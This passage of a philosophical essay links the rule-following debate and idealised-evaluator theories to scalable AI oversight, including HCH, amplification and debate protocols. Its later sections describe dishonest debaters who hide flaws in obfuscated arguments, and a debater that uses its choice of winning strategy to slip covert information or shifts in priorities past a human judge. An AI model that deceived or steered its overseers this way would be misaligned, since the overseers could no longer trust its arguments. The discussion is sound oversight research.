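Martin Kusch argued in 2005 that appeals to unlimited memory depart from ordinary scientific method and are unlike the idealisations scientists accept. Kowalenko (2009), in *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws*, replies that Kusch misdescribes both idealisations and laws that hold "other things being equal". He says neither is supposed to approximate how agents actually behave. If he is right, the difference between a real adder and an ideal one is not by itself an objection.

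Fodor's reply answers Kripke's doubt about enlarged brains well, but it is weaker against the charge of circularity because it has to start from a psychological law. Physicists have independent evidence for the gas law, since real gases follow it more closely as they become thinner. But the reviewer's responses fit two psychological laws equally well. Under the first, she checks that a program does what the user asked, and under the second, she reads until she is satisfied. If we remove the limits on her memory, the first law leads towards Rule A and the second towards a more patient form of Rule B.

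### Replacing a limit or ignoring it

Podlaskowski and Jones (2012), in *Idealizing, Abstracting, And Semantic Dispositionalism*, think Kripke's objection defeats the appeal to idealised dispositions but not a closely related one. They trace the circularity to the fact that we can idealise the same trait in many ways, which they call the *problem of multiplicity*. We can idealise the Earth's shape as a perfect sphere, a point, or a flat surface. Likewise, we can imagine a person with the memory of a pocket calculator, or with unlimited memory in a carbon-based or silicon-based brain.

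These versions of a person may behave differently. Perhaps the carbon-based one would add while the silicon-based one would follow quus. If we say that the carbon-based version shows what the woman means, we need a reason, and the only obvious one is that she means addition. Philosophy lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare contain a short version of the same objection, that if there is no sure way to extrapolate a person's sums, there is even less of a sure way to idealise her whole cognitive makeup.

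Specifying that the person's memory is unlimited does not help, because an unlimited memory might be made of carbon or silicon, and its structure might affect how she uses words. Podlaskowski and Jones add that we can't insist that she keep her own kind of brain, because it may be unable to support an unlimited memory.

Their solution is to leave the trait out. They distinguish a physical *parameter*, such as temperature or memory capacity, from a *quantity*, which is a particular amount of it. To *idealise* a parameter is to give it a quantity that the real system does not have, while to *abstract* from it is to give it no quantity. A model of the planets' orbits that treats each planet as a point idealises their size. If the model leaves out their temperature, it abstracts from it. Idealising a parameter means choosing among endless false quantities, and abstracting from it avoids that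 choice because there is only one way to leave it blank.

On the resulting theory, what a person means by a word depends on how a model of her would be disposed to apply it in optimal conditions. The model leaves out the traits that are irrelevant to her competence with the word and adds no new ones. If limited memory and a limited lifespan are among the irrelevant traits, the model's dispositions are no longer finite, and nobody has to choose whether it is made of carbon or silicon.

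Podlaskowski and Jones distinguish the traits a person needs to *have* a disposition from those she needs to *display* it. They use this distinction to answer an obvious objection, that a model with no particular memory has no particular dispositions either. A computer with the right processor and graphics card has the capacity to run a game, even if its monitor is too basic to show it. On their view, memory may likewise be needed only to display a disposition, not to have one.

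They also have to explain how we know which traits to leave out, since Kripke could say that this choice assumes what the person means. They reply that the choice depends on general features of meaning, not on the meaning of any particular word. They cite Ruth Millikan as an example, who uses evolutionary theory to pick out the traits that matter for meaning in general. We can't use the same method to decide how to idealise a trait, because the carbon-based and silicon-based versions would both be competent speakers, even if they meant different things.

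Ignoring a limit can yield a verdict where replacing it does not, if the verdict doesn't depend on the ignored trait. An astronomer can leave out the planets' temperatures because heat makes practically no difference to their orbits. Similarly, the procedure for each column in long addition is the same however many columns there are, and a person's memory and lifespan mainly limit how far she gets. If we already know that she is following this procedure, we can ignore those limits and say what the answer is.

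In code review, however, a fault can arise because line 300 stores a date in one format and line 41,000 reads it in another. Whether the reviewer notices depends on what she still remembers when she reaches line 41,000, so a model that doesn't specify her memory doesn't determine her verdict. If we say that memory only affects whether she displays her competence, we have to say what that competence is. If it is a competence in establishing that programs work, forgetting line 300 is a limit we can ignore, and without it she would reject the program. If it is a competence in telling whether a program satisfies her, forgetting line 300 is part of how she came to be satisfied. General facts about meaning might show that memory is irrelevant to understanding the word "approve", but they seem unlikely to show whether her approval was about the program working or about it satisfying her.

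Podlaskowski and Jones say that their theory avoids the finitude problem only if research shows that the traits that make us finite are irrelevant to competence. They also say that abstraction does not explain why some answers are correct and others mistaken, and they rely on other people's accounts of optimal conditions to explain that. They do not claim to have refuted the sceptic. Podlaskowski has since argued that even theories based on dispositions to do simple tasks, each short enough to grasp all at once, need abstraction to cover every case.

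### Why improve the evaluator at all?

Philosophers of ethics have had a parallel argument about desires. Many hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were better informed. David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what justifies adding that condition. In his example, we may charge a watch's battery or have it cleaned before relying on it, because there is a correct time and this helps the watch track it. But if the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to charge the battery, since whatever the watch showed would be right.

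Enoch draws a dilemma from this. If a person's responses determine what is good for her, her actual responses should be enough, but they give obviously bad results. If we correct them to get better results, we seem to rely on some standard of goodness that does not depend on her responses. Many different idealisations might fit our firm opinions about what is good for people, so a good fit is not enough to justify any one of them.

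The dilemma applies to approval. When we replace the reviewer's ten-minute verdict with the expert's because the expert catches the leap-year fault, we treat her as a more reliable detector of faults. The fault, not anyone's approval, then seems to make her verdict correct.

Sobel offers the best-known reply. He compares idealisation with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can do this without any opinion about which flavour ought to win. They aim to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and her liking then determines the result.

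According to Sobel, the idealisation tracks a fact about what the options are like, not about which one is good. If someone's desire for a thing would disappear once she knew what it was like, it was in a sense never a desire for that thing. For example, a woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing how badly suited they are. Informed desires are more genuinely *for* their objects, and Sobel thinks this gives anyone who grounds a person's good in her desires a reason to give informed desires priority.

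This applies well to the accounting software. The reviewer thought she was approving a program that calculated interest correctly, but the program in front of her did not. We can tell her about leap years without first deciding that Rule A is the right standard. If she had only ever wanted code that reads well, she would still approve after hearing about the fault. Her informed verdict could count against Rule A as well as for it, so the information does not predetermine her verdict.

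Sobel's argument supports giving the evaluator a more accurate picture of the output, but not obviously making her calmer, more impartial or more concerned about maintenance. It therefore gives no special authority to the version of her whose priorities changed. Dorsey also thinks that a theory based on a person's attitudes should idealise those attitudes, though not in the way most defenders of idealisation do. Enoch was unpersuaded by Sobel and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

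Lewis had defended idealisation differently, arguing that when we wonder whether something is good, we already try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our reactions more when we succeed. Enoch replied that this practice assumes there is an independent truth to discover. He conceded that his objection does not work against someone who openly proposes to *revise* the practice. A company that simply adopts an expert's verdict as its standard is in that position.

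### What a fully informed evaluator can't appreciate

Even if we have a reason to inform the evaluator, we may be unable to inform her fully. Sobel himself pressed this objection in 1994, as did Connie Rosati in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To compare two possible lives, a person would have to know what living each one is like, and some experiences rule out others. Sobel's example is a first kiss. After many kisses, a person can't find out what a particular kiss would have been like as her first. Rosati argued that people take in information from a point of view, which depends on their character and history. There may be no single point of view from which someone could appreciate every life open to her, and a person altered enough to appreciate them all might have no claim to speak for the person she used to be.

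One reply is to make the idealised person forget each experience before the next. She would then have to compare the experiences from memories or reports, which may not preserve what each was like. A better reply is that an evaluator choosing between two programs needs to understand only those programs, not every possible life. Sobel helped to make the case against full information, but he still regards informed desires as the most plausible basis for a person's good.

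This answer is enough for much software, because understanding a leap-year fault doesn't require an unrepeatable experience. The baffling program is a harder case because, if anything is wrong with it, part of the problem is how it strikes a competent newcomer. Once the reviewer understands the program completely, she can no longer read it as a newcomer would. She may remember being confused, or watch somebody else struggle, but her own reaction is no longer evidence of the problem.

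### When the improved evaluator's situation is different

The baffling program also illustrates what Robert Shope in 1978 called the *conditional fallacy*. A theory commits this fallacy when it explains a fact about a person by what would be true under some condition, but the condition would change that fact. Suppose an AI model offers to write a guide to the program. An idealised reviewer who already understands the program has no use for a guide. If the correct verdict is the one she would give on a guide for herself, then it is correct to turn down the offer, even though the actual reviewer badly needs a guide.

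Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) suggests asking instead what the idealised person would want her *actual* self to want if she were about to take her actual self's place. The improved reviewer then acts as an adviser. She knows that her actual self and her colleagues are struggling, so she approves the guide. This handles the simplest cases, but the adviser's extra knowledge can still distort her verdicts.

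Christiano gives the example of an AI agent, Arthur, that has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and thinks its overseer, Hugh, knows for certain whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01. Arthur therefore drives across, even though the detour's slight delay might be well worth it to avoid a 1% chance of disaster.

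One remedy is for Hugh to set aside some of what he knows and give a high rating only to what was sensible given Arthur's information. Another is to let his ratings reflect the stakes, which takes more than a plain approval or disapproval. If he would give 1 for crossing safely, 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, and 0.995 for a detour in either case, then driving has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, which is lower than the detour's. Christiano has suggested that an overseer needs to know everything the AI system knows, and nothing more. That is much more specific than "as much as possible", and by that standard more knowledge does not always bring an evaluator closer to the right verdict.

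### Who chooses the idealisation?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) argued that choosing an idealisation is the hardest part of the problem. He had been inclined to think that a person should value whatever an idealised version of that person would value. But a version of him with full information would need vastly more memory than any human, perhaps a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines this being showing him its favourite world, which contains intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. The machines are computing something he has no concept of, and which probably isn't conscious. He would rather create a world of happy puppies, but the being tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.

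Carlsmith wants to know whether the being has seen something precious or has lost its way. He cannot compare its values with his own true values, because on the view he is examining, the being's values are what determine them. He considers three ways of choosing the right idealisation:

- We could choose it without consulting the person's attitudes, for example by giving her every fact. But the order in which she learns things may affect where she ends up, and facts alone may not tell her how to weigh two things that she wants for their own sake. Suppose a certain novel contains no falsehoods and turns most of its readers into egoists. It isn't clear whether an altruist's idealised self should read it.
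- We could use the procedure that the person now favours. She may be as torn about procedures as about everything else, though, and this answer would make her present views about procedures immune from error when her other views are not.
- We could use the procedure that she would favour if idealised. That is circular unless we say how to idealise her first. Nor is it enough that a procedure would win the approval of the person it produces, because someone whom we had brainwashed into loving paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

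The reviewer's change of priorities raises the same difficulty. If she first reads about firms that collapsed because nobody could maintain their software, she may end up rejecting all baffling code. If she first reads about patients who died while a hospital waited for a readable version of a working program, she may end up accepting it, even though she eventually reads everything in both cases. Each resulting reviewer could say that reflection had improved her, and the original reviewer may have no settled view about what to read first.

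Carlsmith's best reply on behalf of idealisation is that different procedures may produce much the same verdicts, or at least verdicts that overlap a good deal. He expects that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend its life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if his idealised selves disagree about much else. The reviewer's case partly supports this reply. Both versions of her who know about leap years reject the accounting software, and it is hard to think of a sensible reform of her priorities that would change that, but they disagree about the baffling program.

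Carlsmith concludes that when a person's idealised selves disagree, she has to choose which to listen to, and that this choice partly creates her values. He would say much the same if they all agreed, since it would still be up to her whether to follow them. Someone who accepts this can still consult idealised evaluators as advisers, but can't say that their verdicts had already settled what she approves of.

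Christiano shares some of the worry about alien evaluators. He notes that very long reflection might change a person's priorities or convince her that she is living in a simulation. He therefore prefers to ask what someone would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, and to strengthen the overseer gradually, with each overseer approving the next. This avoids having a brainwashed person endorse her own brainwashing, because the earlier evaluator judges the later one. The reviewer can sensibly approve a version of herself with a debugger, since she can see why that version would find more faults. But a long series of improvements might also include many slight changes of priority, and she could accept each one and still be appalled by the final evaluator.

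## Can hard cases be reached by repeating steps the evaluator can check?

Christiano's series of stronger overseers changes the evaluator a little at every stage. Another approach keeps the same evaluator and divides the task into steps she can already check.

People add long numbers by repeating small steps they can check. To add 68 and 57, a person adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes down 5 and carries 1. She then adds 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12, which makes the answer 125. She needs only the sums of single digits and a way to carry. The same steps give the sum of two numbers, each a thousand digits long, that nobody has added before.

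### Blackburn's repeated procedures

Blackburn used this fact to answer the finitude problem, the objection that a person has no disposition to respond to most sums. On his view, the right answer is the one she would accept if she repeated the procedures she is disposed to use as many times as needed. She doesn't have to be disposed to repeat them that many times.

*Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism* (Podlaskowski, 2012) discusses this proposal and a similar one from the philosopher Neil Tennant. To find out whether someone means addition, Tennant would show her any part of a long calculation that is small enough for her to take in and ask whether it is correct.

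The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Blackburn can't assume that the person is using a procedure. Using a procedure already means following a rule, and he was supposed to explain what makes it true that she follows one rule and not another. Without that assumption, we can say only that her answers so far agree with ordinary carrying, but they also agree with a procedure that carries the 1 in the first million columns and drops it after that.

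Blackburn's proposal doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, but it is still useful if we grant that people mean what we ordinarily take them to mean. A person's grasp of a few small steps then determines the correct answers to sums she could never finish.

Podlaskowski argues that accounts of this kind meet special cases of the finitude problem even if each small step is secure:

- The *combination problem* is that a person has to do the steps in the right order and keep track of where she is. Someone with a wandering attention and almost no working memory might add any single column correctly and still fail to add. With enough columns, everyone is in that position.
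- The *input problem* is that some steps don't get smaller. The rule for "and" lets us infer a sentence from that sentence joined to another. If one of the sentences is too long to read in a lifetime, applying the rule even once is too much for us.

His remedy is again to ignore the limits of the person's memory and attention span. That may work for addition, but both problems return when we try to divide up a reviewer's approval.

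### Three ways to divide a verdict

In 2016 Christiano described an arrangement that he named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which perfectly imitates how she would answer if she had the machine. In effect she consults copies of herself, who can consult further copies. The code reviewer could use it to judge a program of 50,000 lines:

1. She asks whether the program does what the user asked, and divides it into 50 parts of 1,000 lines.
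2. She gives each part to a copy of herself, with a note on what the part is for. Other copies work out what the user needs and how the parts exchange data.
3. Any copy with too hard a question divides it again. The copies at the bottom answer questions that they can check without help.
4. The answers come back up, and each copy combines the ones she receives. The reviewer at the top combines the last few into a verdict.

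No one in this arrangement has a better memory or more expertise than the actual reviewer, whereas an idealised evaluator would. Christiano thought the arrangement was the best precise specification he had of a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems.

*Iterated amplification* trains an AI model to approximate HCH. The researcher Beth Barnes explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then tackles a larger problem by passing pieces of it to the model, and the developers train a new model to imitate the person and model working together. After many rounds, a single model should reach the same verdict on the 50,000 lines as a large tree of copies would have.

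In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One model writes a pull request, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function's steps, and the second disputes one of them, a call to a library function. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code. Her task is close to Tennant's test, except that the debaters choose which part she sees.

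These methods can lead to different verdicts on the accounting software that miscalculates interest in leap years. The reviewer never thinks of leap years, so her copies don't either, and HCH may approve the program. A model that imitates the copies would also overlook leap years. In a debate, the critic could claim that the program pays the wrong interest for 2028 and narrow the dispute to a line that divides by 365. The reviewer could compare that line with the bank's contract and reject the program.

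All three methods could lead her to approve the correct program that baffles her, because she, her copies or the debaters could trace it piece by piece.

### Does approval divide as addition does?

Suppose the reviewer divides a program into 50 parts of 1,000 lines and all 50 pass. Part 1 stores dates with the day first, but part 41 reads them with the month first. Each is sensible by itself, but together they turn 3 April into 4 March.

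To look for such faults directly, she would have to consider 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of parts. Some faults arise only when three parts interact, and there are 19,600 groups of three. There are more than a million billion groups of two or more parts.

Even a pair of parts is too big for her to handle in one step, like Podlaskowski's long sentences. It contains 2,000 lines, and she can judge only 1,000 reliably. She could use 100 parts of 500 lines instead, but that would make 4,950 pairs. Reading them all at 200 lines an hour would take 24,750 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. HCH can share this work among imaginary copies, but a real reviewer would need some way to know which pairs matter.

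Addition doesn't have this difficulty. When someone adds two numbers, each column affects the columns to its left only through the carry, which is 0 or 1. Once she has written down the carry, she can forget how she got it. A sum with 50 columns therefore takes 50 small steps, and she never has to compare column 1 with column 41.

Programmers try to give software a similar structure by writing *interfaces*, which specify what each part may assume about the others. If the interface requires every date to have the form year-month-day, the reviewer can check each part against it separately, and she will find the fault without comparing parts 1 and 41. She then has 50 checks instead of 1,225. But she also has to establish that the interface covers every way the parts can affect one another, and that parts that follow it will together do what the user asked.

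Some qualities belong only to the whole program. A two-second wait might be acceptable for any one of the 50 parts, but a customer who needs all of them in turn will wait 100 seconds. That total is easy to calculate once someone thinks to ask for it. Whether the program is easy to maintain is harder to settle with small questions, because 50 clear parts can still make a confusing program. So how well approval can be divided into smaller checks depends on the program and on what the reviewer is supposed to approve.

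### Flaws that nobody can find

The 2018 proposal for debate included a proof that a judge who can make only quick checks can reach correct verdicts on problems far too hard for her to solve, if both debaters have unlimited computing power. Such debaters can always find the flaw in a false argument.

Real debaters may not be able to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

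Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes. A standard test can quickly show it isn't prime, but no published method for ordinary computers can quickly find its factors. A dishonest debater claims it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says each range contains none. Her opponent knows one of these claims must be false but can't tell which. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one where she is right.

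An honest argument can look much the same to a judge, since it may also be long and its opponent may also insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. In this example, the judge might simply learn to trust the primality test. The physics debates are more worrying because the dishonest arguments had no such obvious mark.

The author of the 50-part program could likewise claim that all 1,225 pairs work together. After seeing thousands of similar programs, the critic may be confident that one pair doesn't, without knowing which pair or how to justify that confidence to the reviewer. If she picks 100 pairs at random and checks them perfectly, she has only about an 8% chance of finding the bad one.

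### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice chooses a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. This repeats until they reach a claim small enough to check, which human judgement settles. Alice earns rewards by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and larger errors earn her more.

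Suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither debater, Alice or Bob, knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, in which case his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error falls to about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

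Under the main theorem, an honest Alice can win if she can answer all the smaller claims correctly and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the probability of the main claim only slightly. Bob can win, on average, against a dishonest Alice even if neither condition holds. But he needs more computing power than she has, and the amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of claims at each step, so Alice has to divide her argument into a few claims at a time. Three of the authors found and fixed an error in an earlier version of the proof, caused by the way it defined stability.

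*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this result with a simpler protocol. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her smaller claims at random for further debate. He sets the odds so that the claims that matter most are more likely to be picked. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

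In one of their examples, a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of them. If the debate goes through three such rounds, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check. In three hundred debates, the chance of exposing Alice at least once would be more than 99%, even if her full argument contained nearly a million claims at the lowest level.

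But if Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support her, one bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The claim that the program works because all 1,225 pairs work is far more sensitive, since a single failing pair makes it false and Bob has a 1 in 1,225 chance of picking that pair. Both protocols are cautious about such arguments, so a perfect program may not be approved if its author has no better argument for it. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it uses only people's verdicts and not how they reach them.

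The author might look for a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest supplying so many reliable tests that no single one matters much. That could make a strong case that the program usually works, but a program with the leap-year fault might pass nearly all of those tests. A reviewer who accepted such an argument would be moving from Rule A towards Rule C, which relies on tests.

For claims that depend on every detail, Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring computer-checked proofs and using debate for the rest. A proof could show that the software follows the contract's interest formula in every year. The reviewer would then have to judge whether the formula is what the bank wanted, which takes much less time than reading the program.

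### What happens with real judges

These theorems all treat the human answers at the bottom as correct. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when some are wrong and the debaters have to learn the judge's standard from her verdicts. For any whole number d greater than 1, they construct a problem that the best learner can master with d mistakes if the judge never errs. If she errs k times, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. A learner that is shown the answers directly, occasionally wrong, can bring its error rate close to the rate of those errors, but in debate its error rate may stay several times higher.

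Experiments give some support to debate with human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference its title describes, so schemes that replace the human judge with a cheaper, weaker model may not get the same benefit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods across four games. Debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

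Much of this work uses questions with known answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which concerns mathematics, cautions that results may differ on tasks that involve value judgements or where correctness is ambiguous, because a judge may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning.

### Is the composite verdict still the evaluator's own?

Lechner and colleagues define the true answer to a question as the one a debater can get the judge to accept no matter what the opponent replies. They assume that every question has exactly one such answer. If so, the judge's verdicts on short arguments determine a verdict on every program, however long. We would still need a reason to say that the reviewer has held this standard all along.

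There is such a reason with addition, because people already treat adding in columns as a way to find the sum. If they count two piles of coins together and get a different total than they got by adding in columns, they conclude that they made a mistake somewhere.

We could look for the same attitude in the reviewer by having her judge 800-line programs both as a whole and in eight parts of 100 lines. If the two verdicts nearly always agreed, and she treated any disagreement as a sign of a mistake, we would have evidence that she accepts the divided method as a way to apply her own standard. The evidence would be weaker for long programs, because eight parts form only 28 pairs, and a method that handles those well may fail with the 1,225 pairs that 50 parts form.

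She also has to choose the question at the top, which HCH does not specify. Her copies will try to apply Rule A if she asks whether the program does what the user asked, and Rule B if she asks whether she would be satisfied after reading it.

Dividing a question into smaller ones also doesn't guarantee that the smaller ones already have answers. In a debate about the baffling program, the author can show that it works and the critic can show that nobody on the team could maintain it. The reviewer can check both claims, but she still has to decide whether software that works deserves approval when nobody can maintain it. Anyone can understand that short question, but her standard may never have settled it.

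The debaters may also influence the reviewer's answer. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show that a debater can often choose among several winning strategies and use that choice to convey information about an unrelated matter. Each round may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They measure the information in the debate, not its effect on people. Still, a debater could win fifty debates with accurate arguments and change the reviewer's priorities through its choice of examples, as selective reading could.

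## Is the simplest or most natural extension the correct one?

Perhaps the correct extension of someone's past verdicts is the simplest or most natural rule that fits them. Almost everyone who hears about quus thinks addition is the better interpretation of the woman's sums, and the obvious reason is that quus is contrived. A rule's simplicity also doesn't depend on the order in which the reviewer meets her cases or on which examples debaters choose to show her, though both may shape her verdict on the baffling program.

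### Worse by a disjunction

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, David Lewis considers why a person intends addition rather than quus, a rule that departs from addition when the numbers get big. His answer is that adding big numbers is going on in the same way, while following quus is doing something different. The person has no intention of treating big numbers differently, so she intends addition. Lewis called this the naive solution and thought it was correct, but he held that philosophers have to justify it by explaining why instances of adding are all alike in a way that instances of following quus are not.

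His explanation is that some properties are more *natural* than others. On the usual measure, a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of the properties that physics treats as fundamental. Having unit electric charge is perfectly natural. Adding is less natural, but quus is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition joins two unlike cases with an "or". Quus is therefore less *eligible* than adding, meaning less suited to be what someone intends.

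On a theory of meaning built on this idea, the correct interpretation is the most natural of those that fit how people use their words, so "green" means green and not grue. Lewis had other uses for natural properties, including his account of the laws of nature, so he did not invent them to answer Kripke. Scholars disagree about how he meant to use them in a theory of meaning, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* gives four arguments against the orthodox interpretation.

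Rule C does badly by this standard because it approves programs of up to 1,000 lines if they do what the user asked, *or* longer ones if they pass the supplied tests. Rule A uses the same criterion for programs of any length, so it is more eligible.

Naturalness can at most settle what a person's intentions leave open, so Lewis's remark that nothing in the woman amounts to an intention to treat cases differently is an important qualification. Suppose a tax clerk has handled only small incomes, all taxed at 10%. A flat tax is the simplest rule that fits her record. But if the law she means to apply sets a rate of 20% above a certain income, the disjunctive rule is correct, even before she sees a large income. Similarly, Rule C would be the reviewer's standard if she had agreed to rely on the tests after 1,000 lines.

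It also does little to settle the choice between Rule A and Rule B. Rule B approves whatever would satisfy the reviewer on reading, at any length, so it can't be faulted for being disjunctive. To compare the two by Lewis's measure, we would have to define "what the user asked" and "would satisfy her" in the terms of fundamental physics, and nobody can define either. The stricter rule, which combines the two, would need a longer definition than either, but a hospital could still have good reason to prefer it.

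### Objections to Lewis

Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both properties and mathematical functions. Natural properties are supposed to explain why things resemble one another and obey laws. Electrons resemble one another because they share a charge, but it isn't clear that sums resemble one another in any similar way. Approval has a similar problem, since an approved chess program and an approved payroll program may share almost nothing except that each does what somebody asked.

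Kripke and Wright object that we don't compare hypotheses to find out what we mean. The woman knows immediately that 125 fits what she means by "+", without surveying her past sums and inferring the simplest explanation of them. Other people normally accept what she says about her own meaning unless they have a special reason to doubt it. If objective facts about naturalness settled what she meant, it would be hard to explain why they should take her word for it.

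This objection is weaker when the reviewer has no immediate answer, as with the baffling program, than when naturalness is used to overrule her. If she says she approves programs that do what the user asked, and Rule B turns out to have a slightly shorter definition in physics, few people would conclude that she was wrong about her own standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a related objection, that Lewis's view seems to leave the speaker no part in picking out what she means.

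Carla Merino-Rajme argued in 2015 that Lewis's proposal can't meet Kripke's normativity condition, even if it meets the extensionality condition. Naturalness might make 125 the answer that fits the woman's past use, but it doesn't explain why she *should* give that answer, because she has no evident duty to prefer natural functions. Likewise, if a bank pays a client the wrong interest, the client objects because the contract promised a different amount. Telling the client that the rule approving the software was the more natural one wouldn't answer that objection.

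### Shaw's appeal to ordinary regularity

In *Wittgenstein on Rules* (2023), James Shaw tries to keep Lewis's naive solution without Lewis's metaphysics. On his view, the woman means addition because it is "the most regular and uniform continuation of the clearly good applications we make". He uses "regular" in its ordinary sense, which even a schoolchild can understand. He objects to Lewis that we never consult a theory of natural properties when we say what somebody means, and that no discovery about such properties would make us retract what we said.

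Shaw also argues that facts about regularity don't presuppose facts about meaning. The tides and the seasons would follow more or less regular patterns even if there were no people or words. He can therefore use regularity to explain meaning without circularity.

Olivia Sultanescu, reviewing Shaw's *Wittgenstein on Rules* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, doubts that regularity can answer the sceptic about meaning. Shaw treats a speaker's past answers as the first part of a function and asks which whole function extends that part most regularly. But the sceptic wants to know how the speaker's use of a sign came to pick out any function, or even part of one. Sultanescu still thinks regularity may help explain why we mean addition, provided we take the idea of meaning for granted.

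Other critics respond in *Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025). Oskari Kuusela recalls Wittgenstein's remark that the uses of "rule" and "same" are interwoven, so telling the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 to do the same as before would not correct him. Ginsborg adds that a sceptic could accept addition as the most uniform continuation but still ask why the woman didn't mean the most "quuniform" one, which is uniform up to 57 and then gives 5.

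Shaw can reply that he is explaining what it is to mean addition, not giving the woman a justification for her answer. Ginsborg thinks this gives up too much. On her reading, the sceptic's argument has force because it undermines the woman's confidence that she ought to say 125. Miller adds a dilemma. People seem to know what they mean without inference, although their later behaviour can show that they were wrong. If judgements about regularity have both features, Shaw has to explain how that is possible, which was part of the original puzzle. If they don't, it is unclear how they relate to meaning as we ordinarily understand it.

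Even if Shaw is right about addition, his account faces a difficulty with the reviewer. Approving only what works and approving only what satisfies her are both perfectly uniform ways to continue her record, so asking her to "do the same as before" with the baffling program doesn't tell her which to do. Ordinary regularity excludes Rule C but not the others.

### Short descriptions

Computer scientists define simplicity more exactly. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A *simplicity prior* gives each hypothesis a starting weight that shrinks as its description gets longer, typically by half for each extra bit.

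Suppose Rule C takes 20 more bits to state than Rule A, because it has to include the cut-off and the second test. Then its prior weight is 1/2^20, or about a millionth, of Rule A's. The reviewer's verdicts on short programs fit both rules equally well, so no number of them can change this ratio. The learner's preference for Rule A therefore comes entirely from the prior.

Everything therefore depends on how we measure length, and that depends on the programming language. Call a program "sound" if it does what the user asked. We can now invent two words:

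- A program is *quound* if it has up to 1,000 lines and is sound, or has more and passes its tests.
- A program is *quassed* if it has up to 1,000 lines and passes its tests, or has more and is sound.

In a language with these two words as basic terms, Rule C is just "approve what is quound", while Rule A becomes the awkward "approve what is quound up to 1,000 lines, and what is quassed beyond that". Goodman made the same point about grue.

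Changing the language provably alters every description length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translation manual between the two languages. If data keep distinguishing between hypotheses, enough data will outweigh this amount. But no number of short programs distinguishes Rule A from Rule C, so the choice of language can permanently decide the outcome.

We could insist on a reasonable language, and "quound" does look unreasonable. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) notes that researchers have long tried and failed to settle what makes a language reasonable. If we rule out "quound" because it groups together unlike programs, we are relying again on Lewis's claim that some groupings are more natural than others.

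### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann show that relying on simplicity is a problem even when a person's behaviour is fully known. They imagine a learner that is given a person's *policy*, π, which specifies what she would do in every situation. The learner has to split the policy into a *reward function*, R, which represents what she values, and a *planner*, p, which turns her values into actions and includes all her biases. Together, the two must produce her policy, so p(R) = π.

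In the reviewer's case, the policy would include her verdict on every long program. We would know that she approves the accounting software with the leap-year fault, but not whether her approval is a mistake. The table gives five pairs that yield identical verdicts.

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
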